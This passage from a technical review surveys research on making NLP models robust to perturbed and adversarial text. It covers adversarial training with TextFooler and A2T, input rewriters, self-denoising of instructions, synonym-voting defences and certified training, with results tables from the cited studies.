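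Models fine-tuned on Adversarial SQuAD likely use the position of the added sentence as a shortcut. One passage says that John Elway played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the sentence added at the end mentions a quarterback called Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". A model can avoid being misled by ignoring the last sentence, and Liu and colleagues cite earlier work by Jia and Liang in which models trained on such passages learned to do that.

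Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, tested this explanation by shuffling the sentences in each passage, so that the distracting one could appear anywhere. They used a small version of ELECTRA, a model similar to BERT, and scored it by F1, which measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one. Fine-tuning on 700 adversarial examples had these effects:

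| Test set | F1 before | F1 after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | 86.3 | 84.2 | −2.1 |
| Distracting sentence at the end | 71.0 | 81.3 | +10.3 |
| Sentences shuffled | 69.1 | 73.9 | +4.9 |

The model recovered 67% of the gap when the distracting sentence came last, but shuffling the sentence order halved the gain. About half of the improvement seems to depend on position, and the rest may come from the model getting better at telling the right sentence from a similar one. Some of the improvement could also be memorization, because the adversarial set has only 1,787 examples and the paper doesn't mention excluding the fine-tuning examples from the test.

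Chen and Tanrikulu got a larger gain by choosing the examples more carefully. They trained the model on the adversarial set for five epochs and picked the 500 questions on which its score varied most between epochs. Fine-tuning on these raised F1 to 83.4 on the adversarial set and 76.0 on the shuffled one. On other data, F1 was slightly lower than with random selection (83.6 compared with 84.2 on original SQuAD, and 46.9 compared with 48.0 on a separate set of trivia questions), although they claim that their selection does less damage there.

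### Reasoning about tables

In *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on InfoTabS, an entailment dataset in which each premise is a table of facts from Wikipedia. The model scored 72.7% on the standard test set. They then fine-tuned separate copies of it, each on 500 examples of one kind of edit.

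| Edit to the hypothesis | Meaning preserved? | Accuracy on that edit | Accuracy on the standard test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | Yes | 57.3% → 59.2% | 72.7% → 75.3% |
| Paraphrases | Yes | 67.1% → 66.8% | 72.7% → 73.6% |
| Added negation | No | 46.9% → 71.9% | 72.7% → 66.9% |
| Changed numbers | No | 67.2% → 85.4% | 72.7% → 62.1% |
| Changed places | No | 70.2% → 86.1% | 72.7% → 55.8% |

The model barely improved on the edits that preserve meaning. The large gains were on edits that usually change the correct label, and they came with a drop of up to 17 points on ordinary examples. Accuracy on changed numbers rose well above the model's original accuracy on unedited text. Better reading alone should only raise it to that level, so the model may have learned that an altered number or place usually means "contradiction". Training on changed numbers also raised accuracy on changed places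 to 83.0%, which is expected if the two sets share such a pattern.

Fine-tuning on a mixture of 500 examples of each kind of edit, 2,500 in total, avoided most of the drop in accuracy on the standard test set. The model scored 72.6% on that set and kept most of its gains on negation, numbers and places, but it still didn't improve on typos or paraphrases.

An earlier experiment on the same dataset shows how missing labels can distort the test. *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?* (Gupta, Bhat and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 100 edited hypotheses, many of which had a new correct label. Accuracy on hypotheses with changed labels rose from 51.5% to 57.9%, but accuracy on the standard test set fell from 74.9% to 67.4%.

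They suggest that the model relied on patterns in the original data that no longer held. But their edited examples included no neutral hypotheses. On a sample of original hypotheses that also excluded neutral ones, accuracy fell by less than one point, from 68.9% to 68.1%. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore probably came from neutral hypotheses, which the model now recognised less often.

Missing labels don't explain every such loss of accuracy. When Gupta, Bhat and colleagues fine-tuned the model on tables with altered facts instead, again without neutral examples, its accuracy on original entailment and contradiction examples fell by six points.

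### Large language models

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues also fine-tuned three larger models on a mixture of edits. Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 improved, but a Flan-T5 model with 0.8 billion weights did not.

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, ran a related experiment on a much larger scale. They took models that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions and fine-tuned them on about 123,000 examples, leaving the instructions intact in one version and altering all of them in another. The alterations were misspellings and deleted, shuffled, replaced or inserted words. Only some of these preserve meaning. One replacement turned a request for a "shorter" paragraph into a request for a "new" one.

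The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. The last column applies the formula for $R$ to the models trained on intact and altered instructions.

| Model | Trained on intact, tested on intact | Trained on intact, tested on altered | Trained on altered, tested on altered | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion weights | 65.8% | 60.7% | 61.2% | 10% |
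| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 78.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 74.3% | 68.9% | 69.2% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 85.8% | 80.5% | 80.6% | 2% |

Training on altered instructions barely reduced performance on intact ones, but it recovered little of the performance lost to the alterations. Only the larger Llama model gained more than the variation between repeated test runs. ESIM, by contrast, recovered 90% from 100 tautologies. The recovery here was probably smaller because six kinds of random damage have no single pattern to learn. Some of the damage also removes information that training can't restore.

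Another reason may be that these models don't need the instruction much during training. Alajrami and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Llama model on instructions with all the words shuffled, and it did about as well on ordinary tests as one trained on intact instructions. They suggest that the model can often infer the task from the rest of the input. If so, fine-tuning on damaged instructions may do little to teach it to read them.

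(Their results on school mathematics look like a scoring error. The smaller Qwen model's accuracy fell from 80.6% to 12.6% when they altered a quarter of the instructions, but was 44.6% when they altered all of them.)

### Repairing the text instead of the model

A developer can also leave the classifier alone and try to undo the perturbation before the text reaches it. Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, trained a T5 model with 220 million weights to do this. They ran TextFooler on the training texts and kept the version after every swap, not just the last one. The rewriter $T$ learns to turn each altered version $\hat{x}_i$ back into the original $x$, and to leave unaltered text as it is:

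$$T(\hat{x}_i) = x \quad \text{and} \quad T(x) = x$$

In the earlier invented example, TextFooler changed "A moving story with superb acting" first to "A moving story with wondrous acting" and then to "A stirring story with wondrous acting". The rewriter would train on both altered versions, with the original sentence as the correct output.

The table shows results for a BERT classifier. The attacker could query the rewriter and classifier together, so these figures measure more than recovery on stored texts.

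| Test set | TextFooler's success rate, without and with rewriter | Clean accuracy, without and with rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.2% → 76.0% | 92.4% → 92.0% |
| MR | 89.3% → 78.9% | 84.2% → 84.3% |
| AG News | 81.8% → 27.0% | 94.9% → 94.7% |
| MultiNLI | 98.9% → 83.9% | 83.5% → 83.0% |

Fine-tuning raises accuracy under attack from about 17% to 69% on AG News, but only from 4% to 22% on SST-2. These figures are calculated as $A' = A(1-s)$, where $A$ is clean accuracy and $s$ is the attack's success rate. Fine-tuning lowers clean accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

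The rewriter helps less against attacks it wasn't trained on. On SST-2, it lowered the success rate of a typo attack from 81.4% to 74.7% and left BAE's almost unchanged, at about 66%. The rewriter trained on attacks against BERT protected RoBERTa on SST-2 about as well as it protected BERT, without further training. On AG News, the same rewriter lowered TextFooler's success rate to 69.2%, a much smaller reduction than a rewriter trained on news achieved, and reduced clean accuracy by about one point.

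The rewriter's size greatly affects how many attacks succeed. Averaged over five attacks on SST-2, the attack success rate was about 80% without a rewriter, 78% with one of 60 million weights and 54% with one of 3 billion. A developer would therefore need a rewriter many times larger than BERT to stop nearly half of the attacks. Even the 220-million-weight version takes 95 milliseconds per text, compared with 22 for a defence that retrains the classifier.

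Large language models can restore altered instructions themselves. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025), Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues altered the instruction for a classification task but not the texts to be classified. In a method called self-denoising, they gave the model three examples of altered and restored instructions and asked it to restore the altered one. The model then used its restored version for the task. It did this restoration either once or repeatedly, stopping when the instruction no longer changed or after five passes. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on about 2,900 pairs of altered and original texts.

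The measure is the relative loss of accuracy, which is one minus the ratio of accuracy with the altered instruction to accuracy with the original one. The results are averages for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and a Flan-T5 model on three tasks.

| Method | Relative loss, TextFooler | Relative loss, typos | Accuracy with original instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 17.4% | 7.7% | 80.1% |
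| Self-denoising, one pass | 13.0% | 1.6% | 80.0% |
| Self-denoising, up to five passes | 12.5% | 1.5% | 80.0% |
| Fine-tuned self-denoising, up to five passes | 7.2% | 3.0% | 79.1% |

Across both kinds of alteration, the three methods reduced the average loss by 42%, 44% and 59%. The methods differ little in accuracy. Altered instructions lower accuracy from 80% to roughly 70%. Simple self-denoising raises it to about 74%, and the fine-tuned version raises it to about 75% but lowers accuracy on unaltered instructions by one point.

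Typos are much easier to repair than TextFooler's substitutions, which often destroy the meaning. In one example given to the models, TextFooler changed "the given pair of sentences" to "the made coupling of condemns". But the attack leaves class names intact, so the models can still infer a good deal about the task from words such as "positive" and "negative".

Self-denoising also faced an easier test than the T5 rewriter did. Agrawal and colleagues' formula for the loss uses the same altered instruction for every method, which suggests that the attacker searched for instructions that mislead the undefended model, without trying to get past the repair step.

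## Whether training on adversarial examples protects against new attacks

Adversarial training usually makes a model much better at classifying the texts that used to fool it, but new attacks on the trained model often still succeed. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, trained BERT on altered IMDB reviews. The trained model correctly classified 94% of the reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool an ordinary BERT model. But when they ran TextFooler against the trained model itself, the attack succeeded on 66% of reviews, compared with 85% for ordinary BERT.

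### The training loss and the source of the altered texts

Adversarial training combines the loss on an original text $x$ with the loss on an altered version $x'$, using the original label $y$ for both:

$$(1-a)\,L(x, y) + a\,L(x', y)$$

The weight $a$ sets how much the altered text counts. With $a = 0$ this is ordinary training, and with $a = 1$ the model trains only on altered texts. If a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.98 on the original and 0.10 on the altered version, the losses are $-\ln 0.98 = 0.02$ and $-\ln 0.10 = 2.30$. With $a = 0.5$ the combined loss is 1.16, and nearly all of it comes from the altered text. Many researchers instead add altered texts to the training set, and the number they add determines how much those texts count.

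The least compute-intensive way to use an attack in training is to run it once against an ordinary model and store the results, but even this can be slow. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) notes that earlier word-level adversarial training used only a limited number of pre-generated examples because the attacks were inefficient.

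A more demanding method attacks the current model again before every epoch, so that the altered texts keep up with its changing weaknesses. Yoo and Qi designed A2T, short for "Attacking to Training", to make this affordable. TextFooler's deletion test takes over 200 extra runs of the model for an average IMDB review. A2T instead measures a word's importance by the gradient of the loss with respect to its vector $e_i$:

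$$I(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} L(\theta, x, y) \rVert_1$$

A2T measures a word's importance by summing the absolute values of the entries in its gradient. One forward and one backward pass give the importance of every word in the text. A2T also checks sentence similarity with a smaller network that needs about a tenth of the memory.

Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 17,268 seconds with TextFooler and 5,988 seconds with A2T. At those speeds, one pass over the 20,000 training reviews would take about 96 hours with TextFooler and 33 hours with A2T. Yoo and Qi train for one ordinary epoch and then three adversarial ones. To save more time, they generate altered texts equal in number to only 20% of the training set in each adversarial epoch. On IMDB, higher percentages didn't make the model more robust.

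The cheapest method of all skips the search and replaces words with random synonyms.

### Why a fresh attack is a harder test

Let $A(\theta, x, y)$ be the altered version of a text $x$ with label $y$ that an attack finds against a model with weights $\theta$, and let $\theta'$ be the weights after adversarial training. The new model's accuracy can be measured on stored texts $A(\theta, x, y)$, which were found using the old weights, or on $A(\theta', x, y)$, which requires running the attack again on the new weights.

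A test on stored adversarial examples uses one altered version of each text, while a new attack searches through many and succeeds if the model misclassifies any version it tries. A text with $N$ replaceable words and $M$ possible substitutes for each has $(M+1)^N - 1$ altered versions. With ten replaceable words and five substitutes each, that is about 60 million. A model that classified 99.9% of them correctly would still misclassify about 60,000.

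Yoo and Qi report both tests for BERT trained with A2T. The table gives the results for TextFooler.

| Test set | Stored texts classified correctly after training | Fresh attack's success, ordinary BERT | Fresh attack's success, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 94.0% | 85.0% | 66.0% |
| Yelp | 87.2% | 55.9% | 57.9% |
| MR | 57.6% | 91.6% | 90.6% |
| SNLI | 42.0% | 97.5% | 92.2% |

On Yelp, the trained model gets 87% of the stored texts right, but TextFooler succeeds against it slightly more often than against ordinary BERT. (TextFooler's 55.9% success rate against ordinary BERT is much lower than the 93.2% implied by Jin and colleagues' results, for reasons that aren't clear.) On MR, the trained model gets more than half of the stored texts right but is barely better protected against a new search.

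The stored test also has a misleading baseline. Ordinary BERT scores 0% on these texts because the researchers selected texts it gets wrong. A different model often does much better without any adversarial training. In Jin and colleagues' transfer test, an ordinary convolutional network correctly classified 84% of the IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT. Two older SNLI models got 55% and 58% of the altered hypotheses right, more than the 42% BERT scored here after adversarial training. The two studies used different altered texts, but much of the apparent recovery may come from the retrained model having different weights. Testing a second BERT, fine-tuned on clean text with another random seed, would show how much of the recovery this explains.

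### One round of stored examples

In an early test of adversarial training, Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to attack BERT on the MR and SNLI training sets. They added the texts that fooled BERT to the original data, retrained the model on the enlarged set and reran the attack.

| Test set | After-attack accuracy, ordinary training | After-attack accuracy, adversarial training | Perturbation rate |
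|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 11.5% | 18.7% | 16.7% → 21.0% |
| SNLI | 4.0% | 8.3% | 18.5% → 20.1% |

After adversarial training, the attacker has to change about four words in an average MR sentence instead of three, but still brings accuracy below 20%. Jin and colleagues don't report clean accuracy after training, but if it stayed at 86.0%, the attack's success rate on MR fell only from 87% to 78%. They call the experiment preliminary and conclude that training on such examples can make a model more robust; the improvement, however, is far too small to rely on as a defence.

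Training on more stored adversarial examples doesn't reliably protect a model against new attacks. Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on the complete AG News and Yelp training sets, producing 103,026 and 179,335 adversarial examples respectively. Training on these lowered TextFooler's success rate on AG News from 85.0% to 56.2%, but on Yelp the rate rose from 90.5% to 95.1%.

They attribute this to Yelp reviews being easier to attack, which makes the stored examples weaker training material. TextFooler had changed an average of 16% of the words in the Yelp examples and 24% in the AG News examples. Weaker examples could explain why training didn't help on Yelp, but not why the attack's success rate rose. Random differences between training runs may account for some of the increase.

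### Attacking the model while it trains

Regenerating the examples gives much better protection against the attack that produces them. Yoo and Qi used A2T for both training and testing, and its success rate against BERT fell from 42.9% to 12.7% on IMDB and from 53.3% to 15.6% on SNLI. On MR, the rate started lower and fell less, from 20.9% to 13.2%.

They also measured the distance between the vectors that BERT computes for an original text and for its altered version. Adversarial training reduced the average distance for all six attacks they tried. The classifier's final layer uses this vector to choose a label, so two texts with similar vectors are more likely to get the same one.

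Meng and Wattenhofer used their geometry-based attack to train a convolutional and a recurrent network. In every epoch, they attacked the training texts that the current model classified correctly and added the successful adversarial examples to the training data. The attack's success rate gradually fell, while the share of words it had to replace rose at first and began to fall after some epochs. They suggest that the model first learns to resist texts with many replaced words, so the attacks that still succeed are those that need to replace only a few. A low share of replaced words late in training therefore does not necessarily mean that the model has become weaker.

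Hauser and colleagues applied this approach to BERT, generating examples with a faster version of the geometric method. On AG News, it lowered TextFooler's success rate to 34.5%, compared with 56.2% after training on stored examples. The test was harder for the regenerated examples, because only the stored ones came from TextFooler. But training took 160 hours, compared with 19 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning.

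### Random synonyms instead of a search

Hauser and colleagues also tried a much faster method, which approximates an attack's output without searching for errors. For each batch of training texts, they use the gradient to find the 40% of words that matter most to the current model, then leave out function words. They replace each remaining word with a random neighbour from the counter-fitted embedding, provided their similarity is above 0.5. The model then trains on the original and altered texts together.

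Attackers tend to choose less similar words, so the random draw favours those too. For a word $w$ with candidates $v_1, v_2, \dots$, the probability of choosing $v_i$ is

$$p(v_i) = \frac{1 - \cos(w, v_i)}{\sum_j \big(1 - \cos(w, v_j)\big)}$$

Suppose a word has three candidates with similarities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The numerators are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 0.8, so the method picks these words with probabilities of 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%.

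The table compares the training methods. All the success rates come from fresh TextFooler attacks.

| Training method | AG News: success | Clean accuracy | Hours | Yelp: success | Clean accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.0% | 94.6% | 0.3 | 90.5% | 97.3% | 0.5 |
| Stored TextFooler examples | 56.2% | 94.3% | 45 | 95.1% | 96.7% | 57 |
| Examples regenerated during training | 34.5% | 92.8% | 160 | 59.5% | 95.9% | 108 |
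| Random synonyms | 52.4% | 94.8% | 6 | 29.8% | 97.1% | 9 |

Training with random synonym substitutions protects better than training on stored adversarial examples on both AG News and Yelp, and it barely changes clean accuracy. It raises after-attack accuracy from 14% to 45% on AG News and from 9% to 68% on Yelp, calculated as $A' = A(1-s)$, where $A$ is clean accuracy and $s$ is the attack success rate.

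A likely reason is that random replacement covers far more of the substitutes an attacker might use. An average AG News item has 43 words, so the method changes up to 17 of them, drawing new swaps in each epoch. Over 120,000 items and 12 epochs, that comes to as many as 24 million swaps. The stored TextFooler examples contain only about 1.1 million, which repeat in every epoch.

The extra coverage matters because the words TextFooler inserts are rare in ordinary training text, and every random swap gives the model another labelled example of a rare word. A stored attack supplies only the words that fooled the model before it was retrained. Once the model has learned those, an attacker can use others from the same neighbourhood.

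Coverage isn't the only thing that matters, though, because on AG News regenerated examples gave better protection than random ones. They did worse on Yelp, but Hauser and colleagues ran out of computing time there and stopped after five epochs, before training had converged. The comparison between stored examples and random synonyms is also uneven, because the model trained on the stored examples for two epochs and on the random synonyms for 12. Training on the stored examples for 12 epochs would separate the effect of coverage from the effect of longer training.

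Hauser and colleagues also matched the defence to the attack by drawing the random synonyms from the embedding that TextFooler uses and setting the same similarity threshold. A developer who doesn't know which substitutes to expect would probably get less protection.

Many of the random swaps must change a text's meaning, since people accept few substitutes at a similarity threshold of 0.5. Hauser and colleagues concede that a text with 40% of its words changed may not be a valid input, but argue that the same is true of the texts the attacks produce. Their method still helps when the attacks are more tightly constrained. With a minimum word similarity of 0.7 and a minimum sentence similarity of 0.9, training with random synonyms lowered TextFooler's success rate from 11.6% to 7.1% on AG News and from 25.2% to 7.8% on Yelp.

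### Voting over reworded copies

Hauser and colleagues added a step after training that lowered the attacks' success rates much further. The system makes eight copies of each input text and replaces a random 40% of the words in each copy, apart from function words, with their neighbours in the embedding. The classifier scores every copy, and the system adds up the scores for each class and predicts the class with the highest total.

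| | AG News: TextFooler's success | Clean accuracy | Yelp: TextFooler's success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random synonyms in training | 52.4% | 94.8% | 29.8% | 97.1% |
| Random synonyms in training, plus voting | 3.9% | 93.8% | 4.4% | 96.6% |
| Voting only | 10.3% | 87.9% | 6.1% | 94.5% |

Without the matching training, voting lowers clean accuracy on AG News by almost seven points, because the classifier wasn't trained on texts with so many odd words. With that training, the drop is at most one point.

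The figures for voting come from TextFooler attacks on the classifier alone, not from new attacks on the whole system. Hauser and colleagues then checked how many of the successful adversarial texts the voting step corrected. On AG News, it corrected 92.5%, leaving 7.5% of the original 52.4%, or 3.9%.

An adversarial text made this way has often only just crossed the boundary between two classes, because the attack stops as soon as the prediction changes. Almost any further change to the text may move it back. Hauser and colleagues found that hiding 5% of the tokens at random also restores the correct prediction for many of these texts. In their tests, combining this with random-synonym training lowered TextFooler's success rate to 14.1% on AG News and 10.2% on Yelp.

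An attacker who could query the complete system would see the result of the vote and could keep editing the text until the vote changed. The random copies would make this search harder, because the same text can get different scores on different tries. Hauser and colleagues expect the system to remain difficult to attack, but they leave testing this to future work. Until someone tests it, a success rate below 5% is evidence that voting repairs stored texts, but not that it stops an attacker who knows about it.

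### What it costs on ordinary text

Clean accuracy sometimes falls as a model becomes harder to attack. Meng and Wattenhofer saw a gradual decline on IMDB but none on AG News. They connect the IMDB result with earlier work on images, which found a conflict between robustness and accuracy. However, when Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on regenerated examples, its clean accuracy on AG News fell by 1.7 points.

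At least some of this drop in clean accuracy seems to come from altered texts whose labels no longer fit. Yoo and Qi trained models with two versions of their attack. Standard A2T takes substitute words from the counter-fitted embedding, while A2T-MLM takes them from BERT's predictions, which fit the context but often change the meaning. The table gives BERT's clean accuracy, averaged over three training runs.

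| Training | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0% | 85.4% | 96.3% | 90.3% |
| A2T | 94.5% | 85.6% | 96.7% | 90.2% |
| A2T-MLM | 93.1% | 83.8% | 95.9% | 87.9% |

Training with A2T barely changed accuracy, raising it slightly on three of the four test sets. Training with A2T-MLM lowered accuracy on all four, most on SNLI, where changing a single word can easily make the label wrong.

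Accuracy on text from another source is less predictable. A2T improved it in six of eight comparisons across BERT and RoBERTa. BERT trained with A2T on IMDB did slightly better than ordinary BERT on Yelp reviews, but when the training data was MR, A2T lowered accuracy on Yelp from 90.6% to 88.5%.

Translation provides a more direct test of whether preserving meaning matters. The team that developed the three translation attacks described earlier also trained its word-based LSTM on two of them, the unconstrained attack and the character-swap attack. They computed the gradient once per sentence and changed three words together, instead of recomputing it after every change, so training took less than twice as long as normal.

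The table gives averages for translation from Czech, German and French into English. A higher chrF means a better translation of ordinary text, and a lower relative loss means more resistance to character swaps.

| Training | Weight $a$ | chrF on ordinary text | Relative loss under character swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 49.7 | 24.2% |
| Unconstrained | 0.5 | 49.3 | 26.2% |
| Unconstrained | 1 | 47.0 | 26.0% |
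| Character swaps | 0.5 | 49.9 | 18.9% |
| Character swaps | 1 | 49.4 | 16.5% |

With $a = 1$, unconstrained training lowers the model's score on ordinary text by 2.7 points. It often replaces a source word with an unrelated one but still trains the model to produce the original translation. The drop almost disappears when the model also trains on the original sentences. Unconstrained training also leaves the model slightly more vulnerable to character swaps than before, so training on one kind of damaged text doesn't necessarily protect a model against other kinds.

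In the last row of the table, a translation model trained only on misspelled source sentences translated ordinary ones almost as well as a model trained on clean text. The misspelled sentences therefore kept most of their training signal, at least when the attack misspelled just three words per sentence.

### Resistance to other attacks

A developer rarely knows which attack to expect. Yoo and Qi note that most earlier studies tested a trained model only against the attack used in its training, where some improvement is expected. So they ran several attacks against their A2T-trained BERT. One, PSO, takes its substitute words from HowNet, a database that describes words by their components of meaning. Each cell in the table gives an attack's success rates when run afresh against ordinary BERT and against A2T-trained BERT.

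| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |

Adversarial training gives some protection against attacks that use sources of replacement words not used in training. This protection is substantial on IMDB but small on MR and SNLI, apart from an eight-point drop in PSO's success rate on MR. On SNLI, the improvement is mostly limited to A2T, whose success rate falls by 38 points, while the other attacks' rates fall by one to three points.

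Training against one attack may not protect a model against another, even when both draw substitute words from the same source. TextFooler and A2T use the same word embedding, yet training on A2T examples lowered TextFooler's success rate on MR by only one point. A2T has stricter similarity limits, so a model can learn to handle the changes A2T allows and still fail on those that only TextFooler allows.

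When an attack often changes the meaning, a lower success rate may even be a bad sign. BAE succeeded less often against BERT trained with A2T-MLM than against BERT trained with A2T on three of the four datasets, including SNLI, where the rates were 60.9% and 75.9% respectively. But if BAE turns "good" into "bad", a model that keeps its old answer counts as robust even though that answer is wrong for the new text. Yoo and Qi suggest this may explain why RoBERTa looks more vulnerable than BERT to A2T-MLM, since RoBERTa may be better at interpreting text and so more often change its answer when the meaning has changed.

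General-purpose data augmentation, which doesn't use an attack, provides part of the benefit of adversarial training. When Yoo and Qi added back-translated reviews to the IMDB training data, A2T's success rate fell from 42.9% to 33.1%. With SSMBA, which corrupts a text and has a language model reconstruct it, the rate fell to 29.5%. These reductions were roughly a third and almost half as large as the reduction from A2T training. On the much smaller MR dataset, SSMBA didn't help and back-translation lowered the rate by less than two points.

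### Code models and perturbed instructions

In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) applied a similar form of training to models that write programs. They used StarCoder, CodeLlama and other open models that are small by 2026 standards, with one to seven billion weights. The training data was 30,087 pairs of instructions and answers, mostly about programming.

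The instructions were altered by changing characters (such as typos and random capitals), words (such as synonyms and different inflections), and sentences (such as back-translation and a switch to the past or future tense). The models then wrote Python programs for 161 problems from HumanEval, and each program had to pass a set of automatic tests. The table gives the average share of problems solved.

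| Model | Original descriptions | Perturbed descriptions | Average relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 26.1% | 6.2% | 78.2% |
| Fine-tuned on clean instructions | 30.9% | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| Fine-tuned on perturbed instructions | 29.9% | 26.8% | 8.2% |

Fine-tuning on clean data accounts for nearly all of the improvement in robustness that Liu and colleagues report. It raises accuracy on perturbed problems by 20 points, and perturbing the training data adds another half point, which is less than one of the 161 problems. They nevertheless conclude that training on perturbed instructions significantly improves robustness, with a small loss in performance.

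The relative loss exaggerates the extra benefit of perturbed fine-tuning, because it also falls when a model gets worse on the original descriptions. On average, the gap in accuracy between original and perturbed problems is 4.6 points after clean fine-tuning and 3.1 points after perturbed fine-tuning. One point of that 1.5-point difference comes from lower accuracy on the originals.

The averages combine models that responded differently. CodeLlama solved 29.3% of the perturbed problems after fine-tuning on perturbed data and 25.4% after fine-tuning on clean data. DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest of the models, solved fewer problems after fine-tuning on perturbed data than on clean data, both original (50.0% compared with 51.5%) and perturbed (42.4% compared with 45.2%).

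Liu and colleagues also tested how well training at one level transfers to the others. These results are for the smallest StarCoder model:

| Test descriptions | Clean training | Character changes | Word changes | Sentence changes | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.3% | 17.9% | 17.1% | 20.7% | 20.2% |
| Character changes | 14.3% | 15.6% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 16.6% |
| Word changes | 18.4% | 15.2% | 16.5% | 17.6% | 18.5% |
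| Sentence changes | 18.9% | 16.6% | 16.8% | 20.0% | 19.2% |

Training on character changes helped with character changes but made the model worse at the other two kinds. Training on word changes didn't help with word changes. The model solved 16.5% of those problems, compared with 18.4% after clean training. Its relative loss was much lower, at 3.5% compared with 13.6%, but this was because it had also become worse at the original problems. Training on a mixture of all three was the safest choice because it matched or beat clean training on every kind of perturbed description and lowered accuracy on the originals by about one point.

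Liu and colleagues recommend that perturbed texts make up 50% to 70% of the training data. They found that doubling the data improved robustness for four of the six model versions, while tripling it added little for most.

None of this tests resistance to an adversary. Liu and colleagues describe an attacker who submits altered prompts and observes the generated code, but they produced the test descriptions in advance and did not search for versions that mislead a particular model. Some of the changes may also have altered the task. In one HumanEval problem, the task is to check whether a list contains any two numbers closer together than a threshold. The perturbed description can be read to mean that every pair must be that close, and only the examples below it make the intended task clear.

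### Guarantees for a whole set of synonyms

If a model withstands a new attack, that shows only that one search failed to find a change that fools it. Certified training computes an upper limit on how much any permitted combination of substitutions could worsen the model's output, and trains the model to keep its answer correct within that limit.

For a very simple classifier, the calculation is exact. Suppose that every word adds a number to the score for "positive" and the prediction is "positive" whenever the total is above zero. If $c(s)$ is the contribution of word $s$ and $S_i$ contains the $i$-th word and its permitted substitutes, the lowest possible total is

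$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min_{s \in S_i} c(s)$$

In an invented example, "superb" adds 1.5 to the score of "A moving story with superb acting", "moving" adds 0.9 and the other words add 0.2, for a total of 2.6. If the lowest-scoring permitted substitute for "superb" adds 0.4 and the one for "moving" adds −0.3, the total can't fall below 0.3. It stays above zero, so no combination of these substitutes can change the prediction. Proving this only requires finding the lowest-scoring substitute for each word, rather than checking every combination.

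A neural network mixes the words together, so the contributions no longer simply add up. Interval bound propagation deals with this by drawing a box around the vectors of each word and its substitutes. Yoo and Qi cite two papers from 2019 that used it to defend models against word substitution. If the box entering a layer has centre $c$ and half-widths $r$, a linear layer with weights $W$ and offset $b$ turns it into a box with

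$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Repeating this through the network gives a lower limit for the correct class's score and upper limits for the others. If the lower limit is above all the upper limits, the prediction is certified. Training can then minimise the loss at the worst scores within these limits instead of the loss on one altered text.

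The boxes also contain many points that don't correspond to any real word, and this excess space tends to grow from layer to layer. The limits can become so loose that they certify almost nothing, even if the model would withstand every substitution. A 2021 method replaces the box with the smallest convex shape that contains the word vectors, which includes less of the excess space. That same year, Hauser and colleagues judged that training with interval bounds didn't yet scale to large models and datasets.

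A certificate also covers only the substitutes on the list. If the attacker in the invented example could replace "moving" with "shifting", and "shifting" added −0.9, the lowest total would be −0.3 and the guarantee would no longer hold. Adding "shifting" to the list would force the model to treat it as a synonym of "moving" in every review, even where the two words differ in meaning.
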